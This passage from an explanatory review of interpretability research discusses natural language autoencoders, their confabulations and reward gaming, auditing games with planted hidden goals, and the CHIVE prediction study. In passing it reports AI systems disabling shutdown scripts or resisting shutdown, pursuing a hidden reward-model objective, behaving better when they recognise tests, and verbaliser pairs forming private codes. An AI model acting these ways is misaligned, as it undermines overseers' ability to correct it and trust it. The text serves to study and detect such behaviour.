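3. The explanation receives the reward r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², which is minus the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.
4. Training makes explanations with high rewards more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

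A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

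The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in this objective forces the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs produce readable English because of the warm start and the penalty.

### More information in worse prose

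The researchers checked whether training made the explanations more informative by using five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the conversation implies. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can show that later explanations contain more information than earlier ones, but not that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

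Writing quality fell steadily over the same period. Part of this decline may come from a logarithm the researchers added to the reward. In informal experiments without it, training was slower but the writing was much better at the same FVE.

They also looked for hidden codes, in which the verbaliser uses word choice or order to pass the reconstructor information that a human reader would not notice. Shuffling the points of an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French should destroy such a code. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training.

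False claims about the text, which researchers call confabulations, were common at the start of training and stayed about as common throughout. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims were true more often when they concerned the text's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words rather than appearing once.

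One experiment suggested that true claims might raise the score slightly more than false ones. The researchers deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy. If true claims earn more reward, further training should gradually increase their share, but the share did not increase.

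### Three reruns in which false claims increased

Four months later, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. In their runs, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

One of their examples shows that an explanation can be both informative and false. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly says that the text gives someone's real name, but it invents three names, including "Kristopher Ellis". A reconstructor could use that explanation to recover much of the activation, even though a reader would learn the wrong name.

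The headline result is a correlation between FVE and a "confabulation index" of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index is

I = ½ × (R / R₀ + D / D₀),

where R is the share of claims that are false or unsupported, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. Its name is misleading, because half of it measures bad writing. Suppose R stays at 75 percent while the defects rise from 0.6 to 1.4 per explanation. The index then climbs from 1 to 1.67, although confabulation hasn't changed. If the defects stay constant and R rises from 70 to 80 percent, the index reaches only 1.07. The three correlations therefore probably reflect the writing more than the false claims. They also compare successive stages of single training runs, where any two quantities that rise over time will correlate strongly.

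Lek and colleagues report separately the share of claims that were false or unsupported and the share of the text those claims occupied. Late in training, both had risen by at most 11 percentage points. The explanations did get worse, but by less than one might expect from a correlation of 0.96.

The explanations also became more informative over the same period. The researchers paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had a language model answer the question from the explanation alone. Without an explanation, it performed at chance. Based on the reported losses, the geometric average of its probability for the correct answer rose from about 60–67 percent after the warm start to 68–82 percent later in training, across the three models. So the explanations contained facts about the particular text as well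 as its general topic.

### Why the two teams may have found different trends

Both teams had language models split explanations into claims and check them against the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted. For example, if an explanation says the passage about Korean records appears on a museum's website, and nothing in the passage supports or contradicts this, Lek and colleagues count the claim as unsupported.

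The two teams also used different texts. Anthropic's team used material like the web pages and books in a model's training data. Lek and colleagues trained on documents of at least 128 tokens (words or parts of words), then tested claims on sources from twelve classification tasks, some of them as short as the sentence about Jonn Hart. There are few true things to say about a short source, which could help explain why they found such high rates, between 76 and 93 percent even for the four NLAs that Anthropic had released. But it doesn't explain why the rate rose during training.

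The models are a more likely reason for the different trends. The reruns used models with 7 to 12 billion weights, while Anthropic's team studied its commercial Claude models. According to Lek and colleagues, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) also found that claims became less plausible during normal training, in a study of Qwen2.5-7B. The warm starts also differed, because Lek and colleagues had a Qwen model, rather than Claude, write the summaries.

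The overall rate of false claims could also rise because the mix of claims changes. Suppose 80 percent of an NLA's claims about themes are true and 20 percent of its claims about details are. If it makes equal numbers of each, half of its claims are true. If training makes it more specific, so that three quarters of its claims are about details, only 35 percent are true, even though neither kind has become less reliable. Measuring the accuracy of each kind separately at each stage of training would show whether this happened.

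Neither team's rates cover claims about what the model was doing internally, because there is no text to check them against. These are the claims people most want from an NLA, and nobody knows whether they are false more or less often than claims about the text.

### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the score responds to false claims, which an overall rate of false claims doesn't show. The test used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one specific claim in an explanation with a false one and left the rest unchanged. If this made the reconstruction clearly worse, the reconstruction depended on that claim.

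The original explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is a match no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. This scale is different from FVE's. Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 32 of 1,517 claims (2.1 percent), and by more than 0.02 for 4.2 percent.

These figures are lower bounds because the method misses a lot. In a control, it detected only 28 percent of the topics that Dingeto knew the activation contained. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5 percent. This is a rough guess, since topics and details may behave differently, but even at 7.5 percent, more than 90 percent of claims would have no noticeable effect on the score.

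The audit also depends on careful editing. An earlier editing model made valid changes only 68 percent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the claims' apparent importance about sevenfold. The model Dingeto finally used made valid changes 99 percent of the time.

The score seems to depend far more on an explanation's general subject than on any one fact in it. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking all the content words lowered it to 0.04. Masking removes both the gist and the details, so it can't separate their effects by itself, and this conclusion also relies on the results of the single changes.

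*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a geometric reason. Its experiments compare the explanation of an activation with explanations of eight others, and the reconstruction identifies the right one perfectly. But the reconstructed activation still points about 22 degrees away from the true one, and changing a single token moves it by only 1.6 degrees. If that small movement is at right angles to the existing error, the angle α between the new reconstruction and the true activation follows from

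cos α = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which makes α larger than 22 degrees by about a twentieth of a degree. A movement in a lucky direction would even bring the reconstruction closer to the truth, and the false version would then score higher.

Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read facts from the activations, and they recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. This may explain the confabulations. The warm start teaches the verbaliser to imitate summaries by a model that had read the text and been told to be specific. The verbaliser has only the activation, so it may learn to supply names and quotations that it can't recover from it. Later training does little to correct this, because a wrong name barely lowers the reward.

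### Codes made of ordinary words

Dingeto also found a failure that paraphrasing might miss. He trained small models on invented stories with known facts, then trained NLAs on their activations. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation puts her at the market with a mirror. The reconstruction was still nearly perfect, at 0.94, and got worse when he changed "market" or "mirror". The two parts of the NLA had learned a private code in which false words carried information.

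Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this verbaliser's output, the false words affected the score much less, while true claims still affected it. An independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check on the score.

Shuffling or translating an explanation wouldn't necessarily reveal such a code, because a word like "market" keeps its meaning when it is moved or translated. Anthropic's tests for hidden codes are better at ruling out codes that depend on wording than codes made of false statements that both parts have learned to use. However, such codes can't be widespread in the released Qwen NLA if changing its specific claims so rarely matters. The invented stories also had a fixed template and a small vocabulary, which may make codes easier to develop than in ordinary text.

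### Can a better reward fix the explanations?

Dingeto tried to fix this on the released NLA by rewarding explanations for containing claims that matter to the reconstruction. One method selected good explanations for further training, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the new reward without improving the results of the independent audit of single claims. The share of claims that mattered was 2.1 percent before training, 2.5 percent after the first method and 2.0 percent after the second.

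The verbaliser had mainly changed how it divided its sentences. The reward scored clauses, and the verbaliser controlled where each clause began and ended. Suppose an explanation has ten clauses and the reconstruction depends on two of them, so it scores 20 percent. Merging the other eight into two long clauses raises the score to two out of four, or 50 percent, with the same content. This is an example of causal Goodhart, as was the wrapper that raised the scores of highlighted words without changing the highlights.

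Lek and colleagues changed the reward in a different way. They noticed that squared error gives no credit for some kinds of information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation says truthfully that it is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no best guess. For vectors of length 1, the lowest expected squared error is

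2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that remain possible. Here μ is zero with or without the explanation, so the error stays at 2 and the explanation earns nothing.

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help the reconstructor remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. With the amount of noise in their example, the probability of "right" is about 51 percent. An explanation that rules out up and down raises this above 95 percent, so it can now earn a reward. The full method adds up the benefit over many levels of noise.

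| Model | Training | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
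| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer false or unsupported claims and fewer writing defects in all three models, with about the same accuracy on questions about the source. It mostly kept the explanations from getting worse, since the share of false or unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Three in five claims from even the best of the three NLAs are still false or unsupported.

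It isn't clear why the method helps. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still measures how well the text predicts the activation and doesn't check the text's claims against the source. Among other changes, they also scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the current one, which may make it harder for the explainer and reconstructor to adapt to each other's quirks. Comparing the method with standard training that uses the same averaging would show how much of the improvement comes from the reward.

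A more direct approach is to reward accuracy about the source text. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to rebuild the text from an activation. Their reward combines answers to two questions, one about the gist and one about a detail, with how well the names and numbers match the original. When they rewarded only the gist, the gist score rose from 0.25 to 0.36, but the match on names and numbers fell from 0.23 to 0.20. Including names and numbers in the reward prevented most of that fall.

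The full method invented patients' names in 10 percent of clinical summaries, compared with 87 to 99 percent for three methods trained to answer questions. The rate was already 6 percent before training on the reward began, so the reward doesn't explain why it was low. The model gave the correct name in 3 percent of cases, so it avoided inventing names mostly by leaving names out.

Qualities that the reward rarely covered got worse. Accuracy about the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, the same as guessing without any text. The share of outputs with heavy repetition rose from under 1 percent to 28 percent on the main test. A broader reward protects the qualities it measures, but researchers have to think of them in advance.

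### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even if an NLA got every claim about the source text right, its reconstruction score wouldn't show that it explains the model. In their example, an explanation describes a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second says what the activation does. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, the second can be true, false or missing without much effect on the score. For example, the second part could say instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would be about the same.

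They read Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. True claims mattered most to the reconstruction, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. A score that responds to closeness in meaning would produce this order, because true claims about a text are usually the closest to it. If the score responded only to truth, it would treat all false claims alike. The experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what an activation does.

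The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and then changed the model's activations to match. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

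Adding anything about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to say even numbers were penalised, and changed Claude's activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Changing the activation in a random direction had less effect. The words about reward therefore corresponded to something that influenced Claude's choice, although the result is fragile and didn't replicate on Anthropic's public service.

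Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits can change the reconstruction and the model's behaviour. They argue that the intervention, rather than the score, tests the explanation, because a wrong description that led to the same activation would have scored just as well. They add that the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

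This answer seems right about the score, but the experiments also show that NLA explanations can do more than identify an activation, and that the reconstructor makes them fairly easy to test. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a claim about what the activation does and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, researchers would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they would use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model and check its behaviour. Because single edits change the reconstruction so little, many true claims would probably stay unverified.

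### Goodhart's law or an objective that never covered truth?

The evidence suggests that training fails to make individual claims true mainly because the objective doesn't measure their truth. Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on entirely implausible statements. After training, it reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal NLAs, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. An NLA can therefore score high with almost any level of truth in its statements, and what it says depends heavily on the summaries it first learned from. In Dingeto's audit, most specific claims could likewise be changed without much effect on the score.

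Goodhart's law explains more of what happened to the other qualities. Both teams found that reconstruction and informativeness rose together, so reconstruction does seem to track how informative explanations are, at least early in training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that performance on all their tests improved early on, but extended training hurt it on some tests of whether an NLA can help uncover what a model is hiding. This is the clearest sign that a useful score can become less useful with too much training. Bazzani and Mossing also developed extensions that reduced false claims, including ways to use activations from several layers and positions.

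The decline in writing quality is a milder case. The score never measured readability. The warm start made the explanations readable, and optimisation then made them somewhat less readable. The rise in false claims in the reruns may have the same cause. It would count as a loss of validity only if explanations that gave better reconstruction had previously also been more truthful, and the only evidence for that is the noisy deletion experiment.

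Researchers could test whether training weakens the link between an explanation's score and its truth by collecting many explanations of the same activations early and late in training, and scoring them with an independent reconstructor. If higher-scoring explanations were truer early on but not later, training would have weakened the link. If they were never truer, stopping early might preserve readable prose and useful hints, but it wouldn't make the score a test of truth.

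## Do interpretability tools help an investigator predict or audit a model?

People usually use an interpretability tool to find out something specific, such as why a model made a mistake or whether it has a hidden goal. Researchers can therefore measure whether the tool helps with that task without defining "understanding". This measure is called uplift. Like simulation gain, it is a difference, in this case an investigator's success with the tool minus the same investigator's success without it.

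Measuring uplift makes it possible to compare very different tools on the same scale. An SAE produces lists of labelled features and an NLA produces short passages of text, but an investigator can use either to answer the same question. However, uplift also depends on the investigator, because one who already does well without the tool has little room to improve.

A tool can also help for a while without giving a correct account of the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in a translation model that is active on every mention of a male doctor. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, researchers can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be choosing masculine words because of the profession, which would be a bias, but if it represents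 "male", the model may only be expressing the person's gender. Both labels predict equally well on familiar texts, and only texts about female doctors or men with other jobs would show which is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive.

### Finding a planted goal

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden goal or habit into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the researchers planted it, they can check the investigators' answer.

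Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

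The game shows that such audits can work, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model, because the successful teams also had the model's training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, praises the game but points out that a small part of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search.

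In many later games, AI agents do the investigating, so researchers can repeat an investigation with and without a tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find the root cause of misbehaviour in the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Agents with an NLA did this more effectively than the baselines. They could also succeed without using the data that had made the model misbehave, even when the NLA had not been trained on it, so they cannot have found the cause by searching that data for suspicious documents.

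In other auditing games, Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, and Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret. According to *Would this change your answer?*, tools of the kind it tested clearly helped in these games. It also cites evidence that results vary considerably with how researchers train the hidden behaviour into the model. It is therefore uncertain whether the tools would also help with behaviour that nobody planted.

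### Behaviours found in the wild

To find out, the researchers behind *Would this change your answer?* built a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and tests what causes it. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
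3. An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation found that a model asked to convert a user's code to MATLAB had replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees.

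The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the agent's explanation, even though it is often convincing. They turn these effects into claims that an edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between.

The gap between the thresholds reduces errors due to chance. Suppose an edit really lowers the rate from 65 to 35 percent. With 30 answers each time, the measured change would be 15 points or less about one time in nine, and the claim would wrongly count as false. An edit with no effect would almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points. The researchers also repeated the edits and dropped the roughly 10 percent of claims that didn't hold up.

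### One mistake and seven edits

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds the product down and adds its second input. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product can be anything from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

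The script calls the two inputs "max" and "min", which suggests that the first is an upper limit. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which makes no difference to what the function does, Gemma got it wrong in 1 of 30. The change is

26/30 − 1/30 = 25/30 ≈ 83 percentage points.

The agent tried other edits. The last column applies the thresholds to each result, although the researchers draw claims from at most four experiments per investigation.

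| Edit | Wrong answers afterwards | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | −77 | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | Discarded |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment on what the inputs do | 73% | −13 | False |
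| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

The pattern supports the agent's explanation that Gemma relies too much on what the names suggest. But the agent also listed as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to seem helpful, which is too strong because asking for bugs halved the error rate. This is a good reason to test predictors on the measured edits rather than the written explanation.

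### Prediction with and without the tools

The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools help a second AI agent, the predictor, tell true claims from false ones. The predictor sees the original conversation and a claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. One version has nothing else. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
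- An NLA describes the activations at up to 32 positions in the text per call.
- An SAE gives the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

The results for Gemma cover 1,294 claims. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
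|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools also didn't help Opus predict a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether Qwen answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

The researchers tried hard to find a benefit, but nothing they tried produced any uplift. When they varied the number of calls and positions, Opus's result differed from its no-tool result by between −0.012 and +0.004. Claude Fable 5 spent a night revising the instructions and settings for each tool. The researchers also repeated the test on all 4,433 of Gemma's claims, including the vague and unreliable ones they had filtered out. Several of the researchers had helped develop the NLA and the activation oracle, so any bias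 would probably have favoured the tools.

### Descriptions without causes

The tools did influence the predictor's answers. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the 682 true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the 612 false ones. Its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5 to 71.5 percent.

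In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus was assessing the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can generate text, so Opus concluded that stating this requirement wouldn't help. It lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

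In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded from these descriptions that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, so it wrongly lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

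The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Opus, acting as a judge, found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation alone improved its score by only 0.001. The researchers regard this analysis as exploratory because it relies on language models as judges.

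### Why auditing games gave a different answer

An investigator can often find a planted goal by looking for a concept that doesn't belong. In one game, a model hides a secret word, and a successful strategy is to look at which concepts are active just before the model starts its answer and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. The investigator can do this without knowing what causes what. In the randomNum case, by contrast, "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so the predictor learns nothing new from a tool that reports them and instead needs to know that they cause the mistake.

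The conversation also reveals more in CHIVE than in a typical auditing game. Opus scored 0.814 without any tool, which leaves less room for improvement. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the test on Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, the tools gave no uplift even on claims Opus was unsure about, where its score without tools fell from 0.87 to 0.78.

It's also possible that activations don't contain enough information about causes. The researchers suggest that finding the causes may require access to the model's weights or to the circuits that connect its features. Or the activations may contain the information, but current tools don't extract it, or the predictor needs more help to use those tools. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

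CHIVE also tests only whether a tool helps judge a hypothesis that someone has already proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for suggesting new hypotheses. In one of their examples, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA suggested that Claude suspected the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

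The CHIVE researchers doubt that tools are often needed to suggest hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes of each. In at least 60 percent of attempts, one of the first three guesses matched the published cause. But the researchers knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. One of the four behaviours was planning ahead in poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025, so the models' training data may have covered it. The result is still a reason to give a tool less credit for a hypothesis that a language model would have suggested without it.

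### What a failure on CHIVE implies

CHIVE includes only behaviours whose causes can be shown clearly by editing the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result, so predicting it isn't useful in itself. The researchers treat the task as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. They consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones.

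This is reasonable, but an unspoken suspicion is a concept that doesn't appear in the conversation, so in that respect it's more like a planted goal than like the names "max" and "min". Tools that fail on CHIVE might still detect it. The result is stronger evidence against using them to explain why a particular part of a prompt changed an answer than against using them to detect unspoken suspicions.

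The predictor also had to use the tools without changing anything, because editing the prompt would give away the answer and changing the activations would come close to doing so. This excludes the most convincing use of NLAs so far, in which researchers edit an explanation and change the model's activations to match. It's also unknown how well any predictor could do, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

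### Asking the model for an explanation

An investigator could also ask the model to explain itself. CHIVE tested this with two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits no better with these self-explanations than without them.

The researchers then trained both Qwen models to produce explanations like those from CHIVE's investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate. The explanations named specific edits confidently and were often wrong. Strong predictors already do well from the conversation alone, so a confident mistake lowers their accuracy more.

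*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result: self-explanations helped observers predict models. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tasks may account for the difference. Mayne and colleagues studied classifications based on tables of data, while CHIVE selects unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. An explanation based on a few columns of a table can cover most of what matters to the classification, but a long conversation contains many possible causes of a model's behaviour.

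Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of a model's choice. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, Qwen picked it in all 30 answers and gave its popularity as the reason. It picked the show in only 4 of 30 answers when the show was last.

Training a model to answer yes or no about the effects of edits worked better. Both Qwen models improved substantially and came close to Opus. To test whether they had learned to consult their own internal states, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each other. Each did as well as the model that had learned about itself. The experiment therefore gives no reason to trust a model's predictions about itself more than those of an outsider with the same information.

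### The case for useful tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants usefulness to guide interpretability research as a whole. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer entire networks and now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI safe. It then chooses a proxy task, a concrete problem for measuring progress towards that goal on current models. One example in the team's post is predicting which prompt changes will stop an undesired behaviour, which is close to what CHIVE later tested.

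The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. Researchers had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but they couldn't say how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would let them do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests of kinds that were not in the training examples. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

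Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that SAEs initially looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods could do about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard on an alternative. Beating a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a tool is worth using.

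Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representations of which people and places it knows facts about. It recommends simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

The main example in Google DeepMind's post comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. The result is useful even though it is based on a very incomplete understanding of the model. The post acknowledges that if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused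 some of the bad behaviour, but Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given this instruction, so the same explanation may not hold for every model.

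### When a useful task stops being useful

Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a lie only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test where models write such things, yet miss every lie by a model that doesn't write them.

As safeguards, the post recommends that researchers regularly look for ways they could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, test their methods on different data, and change the task if it no longer fits. It also recommends trying simple methods first and setting a time limit on exploratory work, often two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found.

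These habits are sensible, but they include no way to recognise that a task has stopped tracking the goal. That is hard to do when the goal concerns future models that nobody can study yet. As with other scores, comparison with an independent measure can help. For example, developers could improve a tool on auditing games and occasionally test it on CHIVE, without using the CHIVE results to adjust it. If success on the games kept rising while a previous uplift on CHIVE disappeared, the games would probably have become a worse guide. The current disagreement between the two suggests that success in auditing games was always a narrower achievement than it seemed, not that the games have become a worse guide, because the tools have never given uplift on CHIVE.

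Some critics object to choosing research by its usefulness. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The post concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should work this way. But it argues that curiosity-driven work is already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. A reply to Ngo adds that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

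The history of science doesn't settle this, since people remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. According to the post, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes a middle position, exploring freely and finding objective tasks useful mainly for checking the result. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could copy its approach.

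A true discovery also shows no uplift if it doesn't beat a simpler method. Google DeepMind addresses this by accepting as a proxy task any prediction that would fail if the interpretation were wrong. For example, its researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the direction should stop the refusals. This is a good test of the claim, but it doesn't compare an investigator who knows about the direction with one who doesn't. A research programme that accepts both kinds of test can keep a discovery with no immediate use, provided someone has made a prediction from it that could have turned out wrong.
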